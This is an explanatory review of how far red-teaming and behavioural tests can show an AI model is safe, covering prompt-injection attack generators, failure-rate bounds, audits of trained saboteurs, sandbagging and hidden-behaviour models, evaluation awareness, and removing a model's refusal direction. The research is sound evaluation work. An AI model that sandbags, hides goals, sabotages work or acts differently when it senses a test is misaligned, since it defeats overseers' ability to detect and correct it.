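The labels can mislead too. The existing programs write long attacks that typically combine five or six sub-techniques, while AutoPI's sweep averages about two. A long attack gets credit for every sub-technique in it, even if only one made it succeed. This favors the existing programs, but AutoPI has an advantage of its own because it writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to grade them. The researchers checked for this with embeddings, which don't depend on the list. With one embedding model, AutoPI's successes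 were about as varied as PIMiner's, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the standard attack could break, AutoPI's successes were more varied with both models.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was a much harder target. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and the standard attack alone accounted for 4. The 25% to 400% higher coverage of classes claimed in the paper's abstract comes from AutoPI finding five classes, while the other programs found four, two and one. Each program had four to six successes, so one more could change that comparison considerably.

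Attack success also varied with the setting. The standard attack broke 10.4% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B but none of 41 scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Climbing the Hill broke 96.9% of scenarios in three of AgentDojo's four groups of jobs and 75.2% in the fourth, which involves office work.

### Measuring distance between texts

A team without a list can measure how much its prompts differ by comparing their words or their embeddings. Trained generators often use such a measure as their variety term, and *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent ones discourage repetition by measuring differences in surface text. Changing capitalization can raise this score without changing the technique, as arbitrary text did for Beutel and colleagues' generator.

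Comparing embeddings is less sensitive to wording, but it still measures similarity in meaning. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that two attacks can have similar meanings but work differently, or look unrelated but use the same strategy. They have a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then compare the descriptions. This gets closer to what a team wants to know, if the model describes the strategies correctly.

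Damianakis and Psounis grouped the 4,663 PIAtlas templates by embedding, after instructing the embedding model to represent how each prompt was built. Within a single benchmark, two templates landed in the same group 98% of the time if they used identical techniques and 39% of the time if their techniques differed. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The embeddings partly reflected each benchmark's style, so a team that measured coverage this way could appear to increase it just by adding prompts from another benchmark.

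### How close are the tests to real use?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how close the prompts in two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, were to 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when compared by their words and 0.19 by their embeddings. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055 respectively.

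Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region. The evidence for narrowness is better than the evidence for redundancy, because on two other measures the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

Such a gap matters for estimating the failure rate p. Suppose a quarter of the shop's customers write in Polish and its test set is entirely in English. The model could pass every test and still fail on a quarter of the traffic. To rule this out, the shop has to test in Polish or have good reason to assume the model behaves the same way in both languages.

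But people wrote these benchmarks to resemble harmful requests, so they should look different from ordinary questions about recipes and homework. Kaur acknowledges that they could still be close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### Holding back some of the attacks

Another approach is to train the model to resist some families of attack and then test it on a family left out of the training. This shows directly whether a fix extends beyond the attacks that prompted it, and Kaur recommends that developers publish the result.

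Damianakis and Psounis cite a worrying result from a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on standard attacks and new ones from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. The generator's attacks were concentrated on two templates. The training raised the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks the model had not seen, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

In other results, apparently from the same run, the average success rate over all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The narrow training seems to have helped overall, though it may have done harm in one family. The harm is uncertain because the 5-point rise in the InjecAgent figures would have a standard error of about 3 points if all 420 attacked cases in the test set counted towards them (treating the two results as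 independent).

He and colleagues also tested whether more varied attacks make better training material. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each of five successive batches of attacks and tested it on another unseen family. The attack success rate rose from 20% after the first batch to 25% after the last when an ordinary generator produced the training attacks, and fell from 50% to 20% when the generator was rewarded for unfamiliar strategies. The rewarded run improved greatly, but it started from a much worse position and ended only 5 points ahead.

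The answer depends a good deal on which family of attacks the team holds back. Somebody also already knew about that family, and its attacks are usually fixed texts that don't change in response to the defence. Studies have repeatedly found that defences which stopped nearly every attack in fixed tests often failed once attackers could revise their attempts.

He and colleagues measured this by taking the most successful attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, these attacks had an average success rate of 21.7% in fixed tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of cases, because they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, picked from the vulnerable ones to save computation.

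Red-teaming one model may not cover the next model's failures either. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, reports that attacks found against one model did not always work well against others. A developer who tests a new model only with old attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that the earlier models didn't have.

### Estimating what is left to find

A team can also use its own results to estimate how much it has yet to find. Suppose its 200 successful attacks fall into 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new kind is

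kinds seen once / number of successes = 12/200 = 6%

This works because a success picked at random from the 200 has a 12 in 200 chance of being the only one of its kind. If it is, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The 201st success should have almost the same chance of being new, as long as the team draws it in the same way.

The 6% refers to successes and not to kinds. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, also gives a formula for the number of kinds still missing. It uses n for the number of successes, f₁ for the kinds seen once and f₂ for the kinds seen twice:

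missing kinds ≈ (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂)

If six of the team's kinds of failure appeared exactly twice, this gives about 12 missing kinds. The team would have found 30 of roughly 42 kinds, or 71%, even though 94% of its next successes would be of kinds it had already found.

Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. In an example from *STADS*, a fuzzer sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash. The inputs had followed 447 paths through the code only once each, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later it was below 1 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because a first crash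 would count as something new.

A fuzzer can record automatically which path an input followed, but a red team has to decide which successes are of the same kind. The estimate is 100% if the team counts every rewording separately, because each of the 200 successes is then the only one of its kind, and 0% if it groups them all as "jailbreaks".

Adaptive campaigns cause a more serious problem, because the team uses its results to decide how to look for the next success. Suppose the team goes back to each of the 12 kinds it has seen once and rewords the attack until it works again. It now has 212 successes and no kind seen only once. The estimate drops from 6% to zero, although the team hasn't looked for anything new.

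Adaptation can also make a forecast underestimate future discoveries. Ten minutes into the fuzzing example, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after another five minutes. It reached 83.3%, a jump that *STADS* attributes to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling.

One way around this is to treat a whole campaign as a single trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the one before, has run one trial, not a hundred. A separate trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared results. If ten such campaigns found eight kinds of failure that each appeared in only one campaign, an eleventh should find about 8/10 = 0.8 new kinds on average. The reasoning behind the estimate then holds again, but it requires running ten campaigns instead of one.

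Even then, the estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the procedure can produce. *STADS* limits its claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Similarly, a team that writes only in English will never trigger a failure that needs a Polish prompt. Such failures can't appear among the kinds seen once, so the estimate can fall almost to zero while they all remain.

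AutoPI has a similar limit, because it writes only readable text and puts it only where the benchmark allows. Running it for longer would reveal nothing about attacks that alter images or hide the text more cleverly. In many of the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, the key trick was how the attacker delivered the text, and their taxonomy deliberately leaves delivery out.

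## What does it show when red-teaming finds nothing?

The methods for estimating what a red team has missed start from the failures it has found, but sometimes it finds none. Suppose the shop's new model gets through a whole test without inventing a refund term. This result supports a weaker claim than the one the manager would like to make, which is that the model will never invent one.

Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness by reproducing a single failure, but it can't prove that the model has none. A model that fails once in a million messages would almost certainly pass thousands of tests. A clean result does show that the failure rate is unlikely to be high, and a tester can calculate how high it could still be.

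### The highest rate that fits a clean result

Suppose the team draws n test cases independently from the test distribution and the failure rate is p. The chance that no response is a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, the team solves for the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, this gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher than 0.57%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand. A good approximation of the bound is 3/n, the "rule of three" that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983.

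The same formula gives the number of tests a team needs if it wants to avoid missing a given failure rate.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Finding no failures in 520 tests is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that lower rate, a service that handles a million messages a day would still produce about a hundred failures daily.

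### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

Kaur also calculates how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, so readers can check most of it with a calculator.

Suppose the manager is deciding between two possibilities: the new model fails at rate p₁, or it fails at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worse rate divided by its probability under the better one:

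Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With 520 tests and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. If the manager thought the two rates equally likely before the tests, the probability of the worse one falls only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the probability of the worse one falls from 50% to about 7%.

Now suppose the test finds exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio is then

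(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

For the rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, this is 1.54, which raises the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 61%. One failure would move the manager further than a clean result would. When the better rate is half the worse one, the two results carry equal weight at

p₁ ≈ ln 2 / n

which is about 1 in 750 for 520 tests. A clean result carries more weight when p₁ is above this, and a single failure carries more when p₁ is below it.

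In Kaur's headline example, where the worse rate is 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but both results favour the better rate, because the worse model would produce about five failures in 520 tests. A single failure counts against the model only when the worse rate, p₁, is below about 1 in 375. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when p₁ is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. The developer would still have to fix the failure, whatever it implied about the rate.

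How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose an unsafe model fails twice as often as a safe one, the model being tested is equally likely to be either, and releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The clean result then has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold. This takes 915 tests if an unsafe model fails 1 test in 100, but 92,097 if it fails 1 in 10,000.

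Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent tests. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds of the worse rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. This threshold would be lower if cheaper testing made more tests feasible.

### Many wordings of one prompt

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but near-duplicate prompts are not. Suppose the shop's 500 attack prompts come from 20 templates, with 25 wordings of each.

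Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how closely results from the same template agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the shop's 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to 2.0%.

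Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula gives only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template, is a better method and gives an upper limit of about 1.2% here. If every wording of a template always produced the same result, the team would in effect have only 20 tests, and the limit would be 14%.

The team can't determine from a clean result which of these limits to use. With no failures, every template gives the same result, so the team has no variation to estimate ρ from. It has to take ρ from earlier tests or other models, or assume a cautiously high value.

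### One campaign, one trial

Kaur's rule that a whole adaptive campaign is one trial applies here too, so a 100-message campaign that finds nothing counts as n = 1, not n = 100.

A single trial can still be informative. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the model's risk is acceptable. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

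(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

Kaur measures the result in bits, where each bit halves the odds. Two pairs of rates in the table, 0.90 against 0.10 and 0.90 against 0.85, are Kaur's illustrations. The pair with 0.99 is an extra example.

| q₁ | q₀ | Bits from a clean campaign | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 3.91 | 6% |

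Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, it provides as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts provide that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable models, finding nothing may only mean that the testers did worse than usual. Five clean campaigns with success rates of 90% and 85% provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean campaign with rates of 90% and 10%.

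The strength of a clean result depends on the ratio between the two chances of finding nothing, 1 − q₀ and 1 − q₁, so Kaur's explanation in terms of the gap between q₁ and q₀ can mislead. The gap is much smaller when q₁ and q₀ are 0.99 and 0.85 than when they are 0.90 and 0.10, yet a clean result is stronger evidence in the first case, because the team misses only 1% of unsafe models and the ratio is 15 rather than 9.

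An attack success rate isn't enough to calculate this ratio. A red team that usually breaks models has shown skill, but to interpret a test in which it finds nothing, a developer also has to know how often it would break a model that is safe enough to release.

### Testing the red team on a faulty model

The team can measure q₁ by running the same campaign on a control model, meaning one known to have the fault, and q₀ by running it on a model known to be acceptable. Without a control model, the manager can't tell whether the campaign found nothing because the fault is absent or because the team's methods could never have found it.

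CSET suggests including an unguarded version of the model when testing safeguards. This is a useful check that the testers' questions and judge work. But an unguarded model is easy to break, so a team that always succeeds against it might still miss a subtle fault.

Researchers have therefore trained faults into models and asked auditors to find them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. An auditor who didn't know which was which used transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, to identify all five correctly within two hours.

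Petri, used alone, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was lost when Petri summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. A developer who read only the summaries could have wrongly cleared both.

The perfect score still leaves the detection rate q₁ and the false-alarm rate q₀ very uncertain. With three successes in three attempts, the 95% lower limit on q₁ is 0.37. With no false alarms on two benign models, the 95% upper limit on q₀ is 0.78. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the audit might do worse on a model that did.

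In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied faults that are harder to find. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent had only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

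If a red team had those detection rates and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by 1.6 or 2.4. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had created the fault. With the best tool, the agent was right in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and the gain mostly disappeared after the stronger form of training against confessions. A q₁ measured on one control model may therefore be far too high for a fault that arose in another way. Anthropic has built a model with a hidden goal that withstands red-teaming limited to prompts and responses. Finding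 nothing in that kind of test would provide little reassurance about a similar fault in another model.

False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three normal models and one sandbagger, and had cleared the other sandbagger.

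Once the auditors could also train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models and only one team of auditors, so they can't estimate detection rates reliably. The builders also designed the models to defeat the auditors, so faults that arise by accident might be easier to find.

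### When the tests differ from real use

An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. Suppose the shop's model invents refund terms only when a message mentions a Christmas sale, and one test case in 5,000 does. In 500 tests, there is a 90% chance that none mentions the sale. If a third of customers mention it in December, the failure rate could reach 33% even though the tests found no failures.

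Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies this problem for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger. The result depends on the number of tests multiplied by the chance that a test contains the trigger. In the shop's case, this product is 0.1. While it stays around one or lower, nobody can reliably estimate the risk in use from inputs and outputs alone. A red-teamer who thinks of asking about sales can easily raise the product, so the danger comes from triggers that nobody has thought of.

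Scenarios, like attacks, may not carry over from one model to another. Anthropic advises caution when comparing failure rates from its own searches, because the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models used to develop them.

Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. If the target model behaves better when it recognises a test and the control model doesn't, q₁ measured on the control will be too high for the target. Kaur considers this the sharpest form of the problem that sandbagging creates for the framework.

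Developers can also weaken a test by using it to guide training. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the AI Alignment Forum, raised this objection after reading the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to adjust its training. If a developer keeps adjusting until a snapshot passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model is bound to pass most of them. In Kaur's terms, safe and unsafe models would then be about equally likely to give a clean result, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety. nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic used this stopping rule, which isn't in the system card.

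According to its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, when an audit reveals a fault, Anthropic builds a separate, simpler test for developing the fix and writes training data that differs from both. It doesn't train directly on the audits or keep adjusting a fix until they pass. This is a sensible precaution, though Anthropic acknowledges that audit findings still influence training indirectly. Internal use, not the evaluation suite, revealed the most worrying behaviour in early versions of the model.

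Anthropic also had no warning from its audits of misbehaviour as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. It now calls it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

### What developers disclose

Readers can make these corrections only if developers publish enough detail. In a preliminary study, Kaur reviewed nine reports and system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of failures and tests for a simple harm rate. None of the documents reported how strongly results from related prompts agreed. The review doesn't cover system cards from 2026.

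Even an exact count of failures can be ambiguous. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than a refusal. A user receives one response at a time, so the rate per response would be closer to the user's risk.

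Kaur asks developers to state what counted as one trial, how many independent trials they ran, and how often the procedure succeeds against a control model. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives this kind of success rate for a system that monitors training. For about 90% of known examples of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn reward, the monitor detected the problem often enough for Anthropic to rate it as a severe issue. A reader can therefore give some weight to the result when the monitor finds nothing, at least for cheating that resembles those examples.

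### Can behavioural tests verify alignment?

Santos-Grueiro makes the stronger claim that even perfect results on any finite set of behavioural tests can't verify that a model is aligned. Aligned here means that the model follows the intended values or rules in every situation, including untested ones.

If two models respond to every available test with the same probabilities but behave differently elsewhere, each possible set of test results is as likely for one model as for the other. No analysis of the results can therefore distinguish the models, however many times the team repeats the tests.

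Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a bridge over lava. In the tests, the bridge always had guardrails. One agent was careful everywhere, and another took dangerous shortcuts when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 tests each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%.

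The argument assumes that the tests cover only some possible interactions, that a model can respond to cues associated with testing, and that two models exist which behave the same on the tests but differently elsewhere. The last assumption is most of the conclusion, though it is reasonable for large language models, which can represent very complicated rules. It implies only that such models are possible. The theorem doesn't address how likely training is to produce one, which a developer also has to consider.

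To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print "refuse" when told it was being evaluated and "comply" when told it was deployed. It did this perfectly on new prompts, as long as these instructions kept their original wording. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased them, the model printed the correct label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in about two-thirds.

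This shows that ordinary training can create such a switch, but it is weak evidence that one would develop by accident, because the training rewarded the switch directly. The model failed on paraphrases, which suggests that rewording the cues could expose a crude switch, though a more capable model might recognise the paraphrases too.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use when only the cues distinguish them. The less the cues reveal, the smaller the possible difference. For example, if tests and real sessions are equally common and the best possible guess from the cues is right 55% of the time, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. More realistic tests therefore make a clean result more informative, but in this example a catastrophic failure that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 10%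 of real sessions.

A clean result is evidence against every kind of fault that the tests would probably have exposed. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless or that a model which passes them is probably deceptive, but recommends also examining internal activity to distinguish models that behave identically on the tests.

Evidence from a model's internal activity has been hard to use so far. In the *AuditBench* experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or changing internal activity helped with some models, but the most successful tools used only prompts and responses. Taylor and colleagues' internal probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the normal models' odd habits also triggered them.

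## Can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

When a test samples one response per prompt, a prompt that causes a failure once in 200 tries usually looks the same as one that never does. Testers who measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen. Some methods for doing this search for failures as hard as a red team does, but keep the importance weights that a red team gives up, so they can still produce an estimate.

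### Two ways for a failure to be rare

A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives the bad response or because people seldom send the prompt that causes it. Output risk is the chance of a bad response to one fixed prompt, f(x). Prompt risk is the chance of a failure when the prompt is drawn from a stated distribution. It equals the failure rate p, the average of f(x) over that distribution. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, every f(x) is 0 or 1, and p is the share of drawn prompts that cause a failure.

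Suppose the shop's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Perhaps one message in 1,000 always gets an invented refund term in reply, or perhaps every message gets one once in 1,000 tries. A customer who picks a message at random and sends it 100 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure in the second case but only a 0.1% chance in the first, because there he has to find the right message and repeating a wrong one doesn't help.

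### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of up to 90,000 prompts from a test of 1,000 or fewer. They measured f(x) for every prompt in the test, then studied how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

Their method first turns each probability into a score that spreads out the very small values:

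ψ = −ln(−ln f(x))

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000 of prompts, the second highest marks the top 2/1,000, and so on. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the level that one prompt in n will reach, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and turn it back into a probability:

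ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

f = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in the shop's test, one prompt in 100 has an f(x) of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an f(x) of at least 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| One prompt in | Reaches f(x) of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

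Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 raises the highest success rate of any prompt from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. This divides the exponent by 1.5, and each further tenfold increase in prompts divides it by 1.5 again. Although no prompt in the test worked more than about once in 10,000 tries, the shop should expect one prompt among 100,000 to work about once in 60 tries.

A forecast like this is sensitive to small errors. If the measured value at 1,000 prompts had been about a third as large, the forecast at 100,000 would have been about a sixth as large.

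The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given level falls in a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with how a language model's error falls with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee that the family is right for f(x), so they had to test whether it was.

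### How good were the forecasts?

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make or handle it. The researchers then used small samples of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest f(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and the base models Anthropic trained them from.

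The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Increasing the test size from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

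These experiments also defined failure in a convenient way, as producing one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate the probability of that sentence, f(x), in a single pass through the model, but other sentences with the same meaning didn't count. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any response that contained a key term. The forecast's average error in that test was only 0.17 powers of ten, and it correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt's f(x) would exceed 0.5.

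The same fitted line can forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − f(x₁)) × (1 − f(x₂)) × … × (1 − f(xₙ))

If 10,000 prompts each have an f(x) of 0.0003, the probability of at least one failure is 95%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single prompt produced a failure often.

### Choosing between two attackers

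A forecast of the worst prompt can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two prompt generators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, assuming that a Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt. The team had to predict from a small sample of each generator's prompts which generator would find the prompt with the highest f(x) for the same money.

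Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the right generator 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% achieved by always choosing the one that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice matters most. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were better and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecast correctly favoured using ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

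All these forecasts rely on the assumption that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a generator that keeps writing prompts in the same way, and perhaps for ordinary customers next week. The assumption fails if an attacker studies the model's responses and changes his approach, because his next prompt may be very different from those used to make the forecast. The longest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions.

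### Turning a prompt search into an estimate

Jones and colleagues' method extrapolates from a trend. Importance sampling instead samples rare failures more often and then reweights them, as active testing does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling to prompt risk and posed the problem that several later papers build on.

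They used small language models with one, two or four layers and always took the most likely next token, so f(x) was 0 or 1. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, with each token drawn independently. A "failure" meant that the model's next token was a particular one the researchers had chosen from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

One proposal raised the probability of each input token that, on average, made the target token more likely. This ignores combinations, such as a response that appears only when two words match. The other proposal took account of the whole prompt:

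q(x) ∝ d(x) × e^(M(x)/T)

Here d(x) is the prompt's original probability, M(x) is the model's score for the target token, and T controls how strongly the proposal q(x) favours high scores. To sample from q(x), Wu and Hilton adapted GCG, the gradient-based attack, into a random walk that changes one token at a time. They weighted each prompt that produced the target token by d(x)/q(x).

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate the probability of failure if the tester can calculate these ratios. This excludes human red-teaming, because nobody knows how likely a person is to write a given prompt.

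Each method could use at most 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once. Wu and Hilton compared the results with reference values from about 4.3 billion random prompts. These values are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in that many prompts. Both proposals did clearly better than random sampling. The whole-prompt version did better on larger models, probably because combinations of words matter more there.

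Importance sampling fails if the search never finds the target token, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 scrambles the input in a way designed to be impossible to reverse, so nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

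They therefore also tried methods that don't need to find a failure. The better one records the model's internal activity on random prompts, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in every possible pair. With n records, this gives n² artificial cases, and the estimated probability is the share of these cases that would produce the target token. This method did worse than importance sampling in these experiments. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

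### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

For output risk, the prompt is fixed, so the proposal has to change the responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) does this by making a less safe version of the target model.

Five open-weight models first received 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely response to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so testing only the most likely response would have missed the difference between the two models.

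To make the less safe version, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often. If they remove too much, its responses no longer resemble the original model's, and the importance weights become very uneven. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities and sometimes returned control to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search chose the settings expected to give the steadiest estimate.

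The weight of a response y is

probability that the original model writes y / probability that the less safe model writes y

The tester can use token probabilities to calculate how likely the original model and the less safe model are to write each response. Suppose 250 of 500 responses from the less safe model are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated probability of giving a harmful response is then (250/500) × (1/5,000), or 1 in 10,000. If the tester sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

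In the experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original. It also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and the reduction in samples was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

Angell and colleagues based their reference values on 10,000 responses per question. When the true probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 is harmful, and they excluded questions with no harmful responses from the comparison. The test therefore supports their estimates down to about 10⁻⁴ but does not directly check the much smaller ones they also report.

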